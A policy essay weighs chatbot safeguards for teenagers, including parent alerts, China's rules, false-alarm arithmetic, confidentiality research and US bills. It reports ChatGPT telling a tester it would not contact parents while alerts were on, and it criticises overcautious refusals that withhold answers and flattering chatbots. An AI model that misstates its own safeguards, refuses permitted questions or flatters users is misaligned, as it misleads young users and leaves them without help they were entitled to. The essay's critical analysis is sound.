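| Reasons for an alert | Self-harm, disordered eating, account closure over violence | Suicide or self-harm |
| Warning to the user first | The help page describes none | Yes, with suggested opening lines |
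| Who can end it | Either side, and the parent hears if the teenager unlinks | Either side, and the contact hears if the user removes them |

The warning is the most useful difference. It gives the user a chance to call the contact before the company messages them, so the alert can also work as a human-contact prompt. It also lets someone who was quoting a song say so. But some users would use the same chance to deny a real danger, so reviewers can't treat a denial as proof that the user is safe.

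OpenAI also prepares both people for a Trusted Contact alert. Its *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to ask the person beforehand and to agree on what a check-in should look like, such as a phone call. OpenAI's sample alert tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe or acting as a counsellor. A parent and a 15-year-old could have the same conversation on the day they link their accounts. They might agree, for instance, that after an alert the parent will knock on the door and check in, and won't take the phone away.

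Under-18s can't use Trusted Contact, and OpenAI directs them to parental controls instead. A 15-year-old who gives their real age can therefore have a parent alerted or nobody, and can't name an aunt, for example. One who has registered as an adult presumably can name her, as long as ChatGPT doesn't detect their age, so the restriction rewards lying about age.

Letting minors choose their contact freely could be dangerous. Cha and colleagues' study included an invented 14-year-old who wanted a present for a 33-year-old boyfriend. That child might well name the boyfriend, who meets the age requirement, and he would then learn when the child was most vulnerable. A safer version would let teenagers choose a school counsellor whose role the school has confirmed, or a relative whom a parent has approved. A parent who is causing the teenager's problems could refuse to approve any relative, so the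 counsellor should not need the parent's approval.

### China's measures

China's interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user is in serious danger. The measures apply to chatbots that imitate people and interact with users emotionally. Companies also need a guardian's consent before serving a child under 14, must show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives.

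When a guardian has consented to a young child's account, the guardian already knows it exists, so an alert will not surprise the guardian or, if they have talked about it, the child. A 14-year-old, just above the age limit for consent, may be using the chatbot without the family's knowledge. The parents could then first learn about the chatbot from an alert that their child has told it about wanting to die.

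The ban on virtual partners and relatives takes effect much earlier than an alert. An alert might reveal that a 15-year-old has threatened self-harm after a quarrel with an invented boyfriend, whereas the ban is meant to prevent the invented relationship. The ban also requires no surveillance of what teenagers say about their feelings. However, it takes away harmless and even comforting uses, such as talking to a chatbot that speaks like a grandmother who has died, and a teenager can still confide everything in a chatbot that nobody labels a partner or relative.

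The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the measures in December 2025. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm. This is appealing because a person could ask questions, notice evasions and stay until help arrived. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, decide whether to notify someone else.

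The objection to takeover is that it needs a trained person to be free whenever the software flags a conversation. A company that can't hire enough trained people would have to use untrained staff or make suicidal users wait. It might also make its software less sensitive so that it flags fewer conversations. A teenager who chose a chatbot because it wasn't human could close the app if a stranger joined the conversation without their agreement. Zuromski and colleagues propose a handoff that the chatbot offers and the user accepts. This avoids the last problem, but users who decline wouldn't reach a person. How serious the staffing problem is depends on how often the software is wrong.

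### How many alerts would be right

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if the danger it looks for is rare. OpenAI has not published its figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 200 of them are in acute danger during one month. Software that detects 80% of these 200 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 99,800 would produce 160 correct alarms and 499 false ones.

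The software then flags 0.8 × 200 = 160 teenagers who are in danger and 0.005 × 99,800 = 499 who are not. Only 160 of the 659 alerts, or about 24%, are correct, and another 40 teenagers in danger get no alert. In general, if *b* is the share of teenagers in danger, *s* the share of those whom the software detects, and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct alerts is

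*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The result depends heavily on *b*. In the institute's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such apps attract users who are already struggling. If 5% of their users were in acute danger instead of 0.2%, the same software's alerts would be right 89% of the time, and the company could reasonably call parents with little review. ChatGPT's users mostly want help with homework or a question answered, so OpenAI has more reason to check before alerting anyone. That justifies some delay, but not failing to send the alert at all.

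Human review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and reject 90% of the false ones. They would then send 144 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so about 74% would be correct. But they would also reject 16 real cases, and they would never see the 40 teenagers in danger whom the software didn't flag.

Review also lets the company use more sensitive software, because reviewers will catch many of the extra false alarms. The last column below assumes the software detects 95% of teenagers in danger and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

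| Out of 100,000 teenagers | Software alone | With review | More sensitive software, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that staff review | 0 | 659 | 2,186 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 144 | 171 |
| False alerts | 499 | 50 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| Teenagers in danger with no alert | 40 | 56 | 29 |

The more sensitive version reaches 27 more teenagers in danger than the version before it. But staff also review the private conversations of over 1,500 more teenagers, and 150 more families get a false alarm. Reviewers with three times as many cases may also work more slowly or make more mistakes, which the table does not account for.

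Which version is best depends on how much good a correct alert does and how much harm a false one does. Software alone sends about three false alerts for each correct one, so its alerts are worthwhile only if a correct alert does over three times as much good as a false one does harm. With review, alerts are worthwhile unless a false one does nearly three times as much harm as a correct one does good. Most people would accept the risk of an awkward conversation for a good chance of preventing a suicide, but they might not accept the risk of a young person being beaten.

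A false alert in this calculation means only that the teenager was not in acute danger. Many of those teenagers will be unhappy, and some will be glad that a parent asked. Others will conclude that they can't write honestly in the chatbot. If each month's errors fell on teenagers at random, about 6% of those not in danger would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the errors would probably keep falling on the same people, such as a 16-year-old who writes grim short stories. After a few false alarms, their parents might ignore a real one.

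On the same figures, if each takeover under China's draft occupied a trained person for half an hour, the 659 flagged conversations per 100,000 teenagers would take about 330 hours a month. For ten million teenagers, that would be 33,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of around 200 people, with enough of them working overnight. A large company could afford this, but a small one probably couldn't. Three-quarters of the teenagers suddenly switched to a stranger would not have been in acute danger.

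### Whether alerts would stop teenagers from talking

An alert can help only if the teenager types something worrying. If linked teenagers learn to keep such thoughts to themselves, the alerts could reduce the number of crises that anyone hears about, even if the software works perfectly. Nobody has published a study of this, but research in health care has examined the same problem.

Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three Californian high schools. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information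 about matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. They were also more likely to say they would seek care in future (67% compared with 53%).

The promise with exceptions is closest to what ChatGPT offers linked teenagers, whose chats stay private from their parents except for limited alerts about serious danger. Of the students who heard that version, 62% would return to the doctor, compared with 72% of those who heard the unconditional promise and 53% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. The exceptions put some students off, but the last figure suggests that a company would do better to explain them than to avoid the subject.

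ChatGPT may mislead teenagers about alerts to parents. In the institute's tests, the chatbot told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. This may be true in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would be unlikely to see the difference. A false promise may lead the teenager to say more that evening, but once a parent receives an alert, the teenager has good reason to distrust the chatbot, and perhaps the next adult who promises to keep something private. Such a promise also breaks OpenAI's commitment to transparency.

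Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) studied a much broader kind of notification in *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*. They asked 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the services, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Hardly any said they would stop having sex, so the notification would have led many girls to give up or delay care while they were still at risk.

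A 2014 review by Rowe and colleagues found that between a third and a half of adolescents who self-harm don't seek help. Their reasons included fear that the person they told would tell others. Those who did seek help turned mainly to friends and family, which suggests that many families could respond well if they knew about the self-harm.

These studies are about health care, so they could understate or overstate how much ChatGPT's alerts deter teenagers. Teenagers have to face their doctor again, and a clinic visit is harder to replace than a chat. A teenager who dislikes ChatGPT's alerts can open another chatbot in seconds, so the deterrent effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the alerts cover only a few serious dangers, while the girls in Wisconsin were reacting to a rule that would have exposed an ordinary prescription. Teenagers may forget about the alerts soon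 after linking their accounts. Both studies asked people to predict their own behavior, and such predictions are often wrong.

OpenAI could test this without withholding alerts from anyone by randomly assigning newly linked teenagers to see either the current notice or a short, exact account of what triggers an alert and what the parent sees. If the second group talked about distress just as often as the first, explaining the alerts would have no obvious downside. If they talked about it much less, the company would know that its current alerts work partly because teenagers don't understand them.

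### When the parent is the danger

One of the institute's invented teenagers was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. A tester posing as Amara wrote that if ChatGPT contacted her father, "he will def kill me right now." No alert came, so the test doesn't show what OpenAI's reviewers would do with such a message. The company's help page lists only the linked parent as someone they can notify.

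An alert could harm such a child directly. A parent who has been hitting the child would learn that the child has been talking to someone, and may fear what else the child has said. OpenAI can't stop that parent from demanding the phone and reading the chats. Practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study gave similar warnings about advising a child to talk to a parent, though the child could at least ignore that advice.

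Being free to refuse or end the link does little to help these children. A controlling father can insist that the accounts stay linked, and if his daughter unlinks them, OpenAI tells him. That notice is reasonable in an ordinary family, because the parent would otherwise keep relying on alerts that had stopped, but in a violent family it could lead to punishment.

The harm can also come from rejection without violence. OpenAI doesn't alert parents about a child's sexuality, but an alert about self-harm may still expose it. A 15-year-old might be suicidal because his parents have said they would throw out a gay son. When the alert leads them to ask what is wrong, he can't tell them the real reason. If they look through his chats, they will find out that he is gay.

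These homes are probably overrepresented among the alerts, because abuse and rejection make suicidal thoughts more likely. If one teenager in 20 has an unsafe parent, and these teenagers are four times as likely as others to be in acute danger, they would make up about 17% of the teenagers in danger. Of the 144 correct alerts in the example with review, about 25 would go to an unsafe parent and 119 to a safe one.

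Those 119 are the reason not to abandon alerts altogether. Most parents of a suicidal child would want to know, and could lock away medicines, cancel work or drive to a hospital. The RAND survey found that most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody about it. If the company doesn't tell parents either, some will learn of the danger only after their child has died. Children who are harmed because no alert was sent matter as much as those whom an alert puts at risk, although it is easier to blame a company for sending an alert than for failing to send one.

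A company has options besides alerting the parent or alerting nobody. If the teenager has described violence or fear at home, the reviewers already looking at the case could hold the message to the parent and offer the teenager a live connection to a crisis counsellor. They could also notify a second adult whom the teenager had named before the crisis. If a life is in immediate danger and nobody suitable answers, the remaining option is to call emergency services. That has its own risks, including that the police may take the child back to the same parent.

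Some teenagers with caring fathers would learn that calling their father violent stops the alert, and would do so to keep him from finding out. Reviewers could rarely tell from a conversation whether the claim was true. The alert should therefore still be sent, but to someone else, such as a school counsellor. A teenager who had made up the claim would then have to explain it to the counsellor, which would be uncomfortable but would still get them talking to someone who can help.

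## Autonomy, privacy and how far protection should go

Every protective default interferes with what a young person has chosen to do, and a company needs a much better reason to alert a parent than to suggest that the user check an answer.

Protection can affect two kinds of autonomy. *Present autonomy* is deciding for yourself now, such as what to ask, whom to tell and when to stop. *Future autonomy* is growing into an adult who can make such decisions well. A 16-year-old who asks for the answer to a maths problem and gets a hint loses some present autonomy but may gain some future autonomy. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a large field experiment in which high-school students practised maths with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat interface did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints reduced this harm.

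The same prompt can affect teenagers differently depending on what they need. A suggestion to ask a classmate gives the 14-year-old with the jealous friend a new option and some practice at asking for help if they are stuck, but interrupts them if they only want to think aloud for ten minutes. A session limit can burden both kinds of autonomy. It ends a conversation that a 17-year-old wants to continue, and if the software always does the stopping, teenagers get no practice at stopping on their own before the limit ends at 18.

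### When to override a choice

Philosophers call interfering with someone's choices for their own good *paternalism*. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished two forms. *Soft paternalism* interferes only when a choice isn't, or may not be, really the person's own, because they lack a relevant fact, are under pressure or can't think clearly. If this is uncertain, it interferes only for long enough to find out. *Hard paternalism* overrides even a competent, informed person's free choice.

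In 1859, John Stuart Mill gave the example of a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may pull the person back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knows the risk and still wants to cross, stopping them is hard paternalism.

Mill exempted children from his argument for liberty. But if we treat every choice a minor makes as defective, every restriction on minors counts as soft paternalism, and the distinction between soft and hard paternalism is useless. A company that justifies a restriction as soft paternalism should be able to name what a teenager's choice lacks, and lift the restriction once the teenager has it. For example, the chatbot can supply a missing fact, and an upset teenager may only need time to calm down.

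Steinberg's estimates suggest that 16-year-olds mainly lack restraint under pressure. If so, a delay often suits them better than a refusal, which would treat them as unable to decide at all. For example, if a 16-year-old asks at midnight for help with an angry message to an ex, the chatbot could help write it and suggest sending it in the morning.

Feinberg also gave a reason for protecting children that doesn't depend on their state of mind. In a 1980 essay he argued that children have a *right to an open future*. Adults hold some of a child's future rights in trust, and violate them if they close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. One of his examples was Amish parents who took their children out of school at about 14, which put many careers out of reach.

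This argument supports the strongest measures against suicide, because death closes every option. It gives little support to measures against minor errors, such as a wrong date in a history essay, that don't limit a young person's future. Years of confiding only in a chatbot might leave an adult with few friends and little skill at making them, but nobody has followed teenagers for long enough to know. The argument also supports protecting privacy, because a record of what someone wrote about their sexuality or mental health at 14 could affect how others treat them long after they have changed.

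The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep every option open, since a child can't spend the same hour practising the violin and playing football. A child's right to an open future is more useful if we limit it to things that are hard to get back, such as health, schooling and the ability to trust people.

### What children's rights require

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) generally covers everyone under 18. Four of its articles are especially relevant:

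- **Article 5** respects parents' role in guiding a child, but the guidance has to fit the child's "evolving capacities". Parents should step back as the child becomes able to decide.
- **Article 12** gives children who can form a view the right to express it on matters that affect them. Adults must give that view weight according to the child's age and maturity, which is less than a veto.
- **Article 16** protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence.
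- **Article 17** concerns access to information from a range of sources, especially information that supports wellbeing and health.

The Convention binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Its list of rights is still useful for identifying what a default can put at risk.

The UN committee that monitors the Convention applied it to digital technology in General Comment 25 (2021). It wants parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to fit the child's evolving capacities. It warns that monitoring meant to keep children safe can stop them from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also says that online counselling services should not need a parent's consent to help a child. ChatGPT isn't a counselling service, but many of the helplines it recommends are, so clicking on a helpline link should not by itself alert a parent.

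Neugnot-Cerioli turns these rights into advice for designers. Companies should collect and keep as little data as possible, avoid inferring sensitive facts they don't need, and offer controls that teenagers can understand. They should also avoid business models that profit from a child's dependence.

### Five tests for a default

These ideas lead to five tests:

1. **The company states its reason.** Soft paternalism supplies what a choice lacks, and teenagers can't weigh a reason that nobody has given them.
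2. **The young person can decline.** Once they know the facts and have had time to think, the soft argument no longer applies.
3. **The intrusion matches the danger.** Otherwise the interference with privacy is arbitrary.
4. **It loosens with age.** This follows from evolving capacities, and it gives teenagers practice while adults are still around to help.
5. **It does not withhold information the user needs.** A teenager can't decide well, now or later, without it.

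The tests can conflict. If a suicidal 15-year-old could cancel an alert with one tap, the default would pass the second test but might fail to save a life. Many suicidal crises pass, so a wish to be left alone during one may not be a settled choice. A default that the user can't decline is therefore acceptable only if the danger is grave and waiting would be risky. The fifth test should rarely be overridden, except when the information itself is dangerous, such as a method of suicide.

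| Test | Checking suggestion | Human-contact prompt | California's session limit | ChatGPT's alert to a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its reason | If it names the doubtful claim | If it explains what the person could add | Depends on what the company displays | In the help pages, though ChatGPT told a tester it would not contact parents |
| Can be declined | Yes | Yes | Only a parent can change it | By unlinking, but the parent hears |
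| Matches the danger | For a medicine dose, not for a history date | For serious or recurring problems | The same hour applies to exam revision and compulsive use | For a threat to life, if the parent is safe |
| Loosens with age | Could easily | Could easily, but ChatGPT has one product for ages 13 to 17 | Not before 18 | Not before 18 |
| Leaves information available | If it comes with an answer | If it comes with an answer | Not once the time runs out | Yes, though fear of an alert may stop the question |

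The suggestion to check answers does best, but a small change in wording can make it fail. If a 15-year-old asks at 11 p.m. how many painkillers are safe to take for a headache and the chatbot replies only "Please ask a pharmacist", the teenager has no answer until morning. The chatbot would do better to give the limit, link to the official leaflet and say whom to call at once if the teenager has already taken more.

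A prompt to talk to someone fails in the same way when it replaces an answer. A 16-year-old who asks how emergency contraception works needs to know that it works best soon after sex. Sending them to a parent first could delay its use, and the Wisconsin study of family planning clinics suggests that many girls would rather put off care than let a parent find out. The chatbot can give the facts and then mention a clinic or a trusted adult.

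The session limit is the weakest of these measures, mainly because it applies regardless of what the teenager is doing. Lawmakers could exempt schoolwork and crises, and also let 16- and 17-year-olds set their own limits. Adults who could choose their limits cut their use, and teenagers who set their own would at least get practice at limiting their use.

The alert fails the second and fourth tests, and only the danger can justify that, as it does when somebody may die that night. An eating disorder is also serious, but it usually develops over weeks, so there is time to warn the teenager before sending the alert and suggest how to raise the problem with a parent. OpenAI already gives adults such a warning before it notifies a trusted contact.

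Companies can often reduce intrusion without giving up protection. OpenAI presents safety and privacy as in tension, but J argues that this overlooks designs that serve both. For example, a phone can estimate its owner's age without sending the data anywhere, or supply a cryptographic proof that someone is over 18 without revealing a birth date. Similarly, an alert can name a concern without including the conversation. Some conflict remains, because a system has to read private messages to look for despair in them.

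### Leaving it to parents

Legislators had introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states by November 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, believes that many such bills copy failed rules for social media. It wants policymakers to focus on "transparency, targeted safeguards, and empowering parents", as Ambrose (2026) writes in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*.

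Ambrose proposes a flag that a parent can set once on a child's device to tell apps that the user is underage. Nobody would have to show an ID or have their conversations analysed. Parents would choose time limits, privacy settings and filters, because a feature that harms one child may help another. Ambrose opposes bans, age checks for all users and compulsory time limits, which children can get around with a second account. Ambrose also opposes mandatory break reminders and would let companies decide whether to show them, as streaming services do.

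ITIF does support some regulation. Ambrose favours crisis-referral rules, labels on paid content and teaching children to identify trustworthy sources. Ambrose would also require AI companions that act like teachers or therapists to report abuse as those professionals do. That would help a child like Amara, the tester's invented 14-year-old, because the report would not go to her abusive father.

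Parental choice fits Article 5 and avoids much of the privacy loss caused by age checks. But as with linked accounts, an optional flag protects only children whose parents set it. Ambrose also accepts that some parents don't have their child's interests at heart and that older teenagers need room to explore their identities. For those reasons, the ITIF report criticises the provisions for logging children's conversations in the CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill.

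That bill shows how hard it is to write parental choice into law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), children under 13 would need a family account to use chatbots, and every safeguard would start at its most protective setting. Ambrose praises the controls the bill gives parents. But *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate".

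Ambrose's defence of flattering chatbots is less persuasive. The ITIF report cites a study in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that users are likely to enjoy affirming language most. But users with that preference are unlikely to seek a second opinion on their own, so the finding supports protective defaults more than it undermines them.

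### Changing how the chatbot talks

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, would put less of the burden on parents. Its proposal, *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, would require every chatbot to treat users under 18 as follows unless a verified guardian changed the setting:

- It consistently identifies itself as a machine.
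- Its tone is informational.
- It expresses no emotions and promises no loyalty or friendship.
- It does not simulate a human personality.

A chatbot could still explain things in plain language. Companies could use a more personal style from the start if the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, found that they had completed robust safety testing.

Only a guardian can change this default, so for the teenager it is a fixed rule. The group points out that people of all ages tend to keep preset options, which suggests the setting would stay in place but doesn't show that it would help.

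The evidence that a chatbot's conversational style matters is better. Besides Kim and colleagues' experiment with adolescents, Neugnot-Cerioli cites a four-week experiment in which adults became more attached to chatbots that talked more relationally and increasingly saw them as companions. Neither study shows what a colder chatbot would do for a lonely 14-year-old over several months. It might weaken the attachment or make the teenager less willing to mention being in danger.

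A narrower version of the rule seems safer. It would still allow the chatbot to say "that sounds hard", but would forbid invented memories, claims to have feelings and promises to be there forever, which are the features most likely to mislead a teenager or encourage reliance.

A similar New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from 1 January 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The banned behaviour includes pretending to be human and building emotional dependency (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). Companies must check users' ages by more than one method, at least one of which must work without a government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A rule about how chatbots talk to minors therefore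 still leads to age checks, and the non-personified default probably would too unless it applied to everyone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants a legal *duty of care*, which would oblige companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Its article *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments when they interfere with growth. The group wants companies to test their products for risks to minors, publish the results and answer in court if they were careless.

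Ambrose objects that "harm" is too vague a standard. Companies afraid of lawsuits might block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, which would fail the fifth test. The risk is real because a refusal is easier to defend in court than an imperfect answer. A duty would be safer if it also counted an unhelpful refusal as a failure, as the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study did.

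It is uncertain whether such a law would have exposed the problems with ChatGPT for Teens before its launch, though the group suggests it probably would have. OpenAI already ran its own under-18 evaluations, and it was outside testers who rated the product an unacceptable risk. Independent tests with published methods would probably add more than another requirement that companies test their own products.

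### Keeping minors away from companions

Supporters of exclusion think some products are unsuitable for children, however carefully the chatbot responds. James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, says companion chatbots "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency" (quoted in *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*). Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) separates three problems: missing guardrails, designs that foster attachment, and disruption of children's social development. A crisis referral addresses only the first, while a ban on companion chatbots would address all three for any child it actually kept from using them.

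The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human, and companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexual conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. Blumenthal defends the bill by saying that social media companies had their chance to regulate themselves and that he is "done with 'trust us,'" according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

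The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2026). It then went to the full Senate, which has apparently not voted on it. Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026) listed it as pending in August. On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to guard against harm to children.

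In October 2025, although no law required it to, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main product, for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use characters in more restricted ways, such as making stories and videos. The company was facing lawsuits from families who said that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

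A year later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes this to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so it is impossible to tell how much the loss of teenage users contributed. Nobody seems to have published figures on where those teenagers went, or on where teenagers go after losing their Claude accounts. Where they go is the most important thing to know about exclusion, and a survey of former Character.AI users could have shown it.

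Civil liberties groups also consider the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Ambrose adds that a ban makes every adult prove their age and takes away support that is available at any hour.

Companion chatbots are also hard to define. Ambrose wants laws to treat them differently from general-purpose chatbots, while Neugnot-Cerioli points out that a general chatbot can become a companion in private. Under a narrow definition, the 14-year-old could still talk to ChatGPT about the jealous friend every night, but a broad one might stop a homework assistant from expressing sympathy. Companies also have an interest in the definition. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* reported in September 2026 that technology companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their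 key products.

By the five tests, a ban on teenagers is easiest to defend for products built around romance or exclusive attachment. Teenagers can't opt out of the ban, but they lose little information because of it. A ban is much harder to defend for a general chatbot, which a 17-year-old may use for chemistry, job applications and a question about a rash.

### Who does the checking

Prompts to check answers can shift responsibility for accuracy from the company to the child. A company that writes "AI can make mistakes" under an answer leaves a 13-year-old to find the mistakes. If the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT every week each spent one minute a week checking answers, they would spend about 1.7 million hours a week in total. OpenAI could save them much of that time by making the answers more accurate.

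The objection is right about general disclaimers and about US policy so far, which relies heavily on age limits and parental controls. MacKenzie's *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* describes a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation that found few safeguards in the design of the models themselves. But even an excellent model will make some mistakes, and no improvement can supply what the jealous friend would say. Companies should reduce the errors they can and use prompts for the rest. Courts can support this by not accepting a displayed warning as proof that a company took enough care.

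### A line at 18

Adults also accept wrong answers, so if a default is justified by poor judgement, age doesn't reliably show who needs it. This objection is sound for prompts to check answers, which is another reason to show those prompts to everyone.

Age is a better guide for alerts because most 15-year-olds live with an adult who is legally responsible for them and can act on a warning. A 35-year-old usually has no such person, and has a stronger claim to decide who hears about a crisis.

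Age is a cruder basis for protections than a test of each user's judgement, and may seem less fair, but it is less intrusive because a test would require the company to examine and score every user. An age rule does less harm if protections loosen in steps, so that users don't lose them all on one birthday.

### When a suggestion sounds like a refusal

A teenager who is asked "have you thought about talking to an adult?" after every question may conclude that the questions are unwelcome. Drawing on tests of AI models, J reports that teenagers judge whether a chatbot is safe to confide in by the tone and helpfulness of its refusals. A lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal may look for comfort somewhere riskier. J gives no figures, but the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study had the same worry.

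Teenagers often have nobody else to ask about the subjects that make adults nervous. Ambrose asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation". If a filter treats it as one, a 15-year-old who asks how people know they are gay is advised to speak to a parent, who may be the last person the teenager wants to tell. The refusal may also imply that something is wrong with the question.

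A chatbot can avoid most of this by answering first, making one suggestion and giving a reason for it. It could say, "Lots of people work this out slowly, and there's no deadline. If you ever want to talk to someone who has been through it, I can help you find a group," which leaves the teenager free to ask something else. Companies could measure the problem by checking how often young users drop a subject after a prompt to talk to someone, and whether they ever return to it. Some of those users will have gone to talk to someone, so researchers would have to ask a sample of them why they stopped.

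### What young people ask for

Adults have written most of the rules described here, but the UN committee heard from more than 700 children in over two dozen countries before it published General Comment 25. Some wanted governments, technology companies and teachers to help them deal with untrustworthy information. Others wanted to know what happens to their data and why anyone collects it. The children made these requests before ChatGPT existed, but the requests support both prompts to check answers and clear explanations of alerts.

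In a British survey cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds felt that chatting with an AI chatbot was like talking to a friend, as did 50% of children with special educational needs or certain health conditions. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment more often preferred the warm chatbot, and the high-school students in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops built chatbots that were open about their limits. A chatbot can satisfy both preferences by being friendly and honest about what it doesn't know, but they fit the non-personified default less well.

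Americans for Responsible Innovation could reply that the preference for warmth is part of the problem, since the adolescents who chose the warm chatbot had more stress and poorer relationships. That may be true, but if adults treat the wish for a friendly chatbot as a symptom, they can dismiss anything a teenager says in its favour, and the Article 12 right to express a view means little. It would be fairer to ask teenagers about particular features. Many might accept a chatbot that no longer says "I'll always be here" but object strongly to one that no longer says "I'm sorry, that sounds awful".

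None of these studies asked teenagers which protective defaults they would keep. A company could find out by showing teenagers several versions of a prompt and letting them reword it. It could also ask whom they would want alerted, how soon, and what that person should be told. Teenagers who have been through a crisis may answer differently from those who haven't, so the company should ask both groups.

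One way to judge these defaults is to ask people who have just turned 18 what they think of the ones they had as minors. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the sense in them. Companies that set defaults for minors are making a similar wager, and nobody seems to have checked whether young people later agree. If most 18-year-olds were glad of the break prompts but angry about the alerts, that would be a reason to change the alerts. Their answers would need careful interpretation, because people get used to rules they grew up with, and the people a default failed most badly may not be there to ask.
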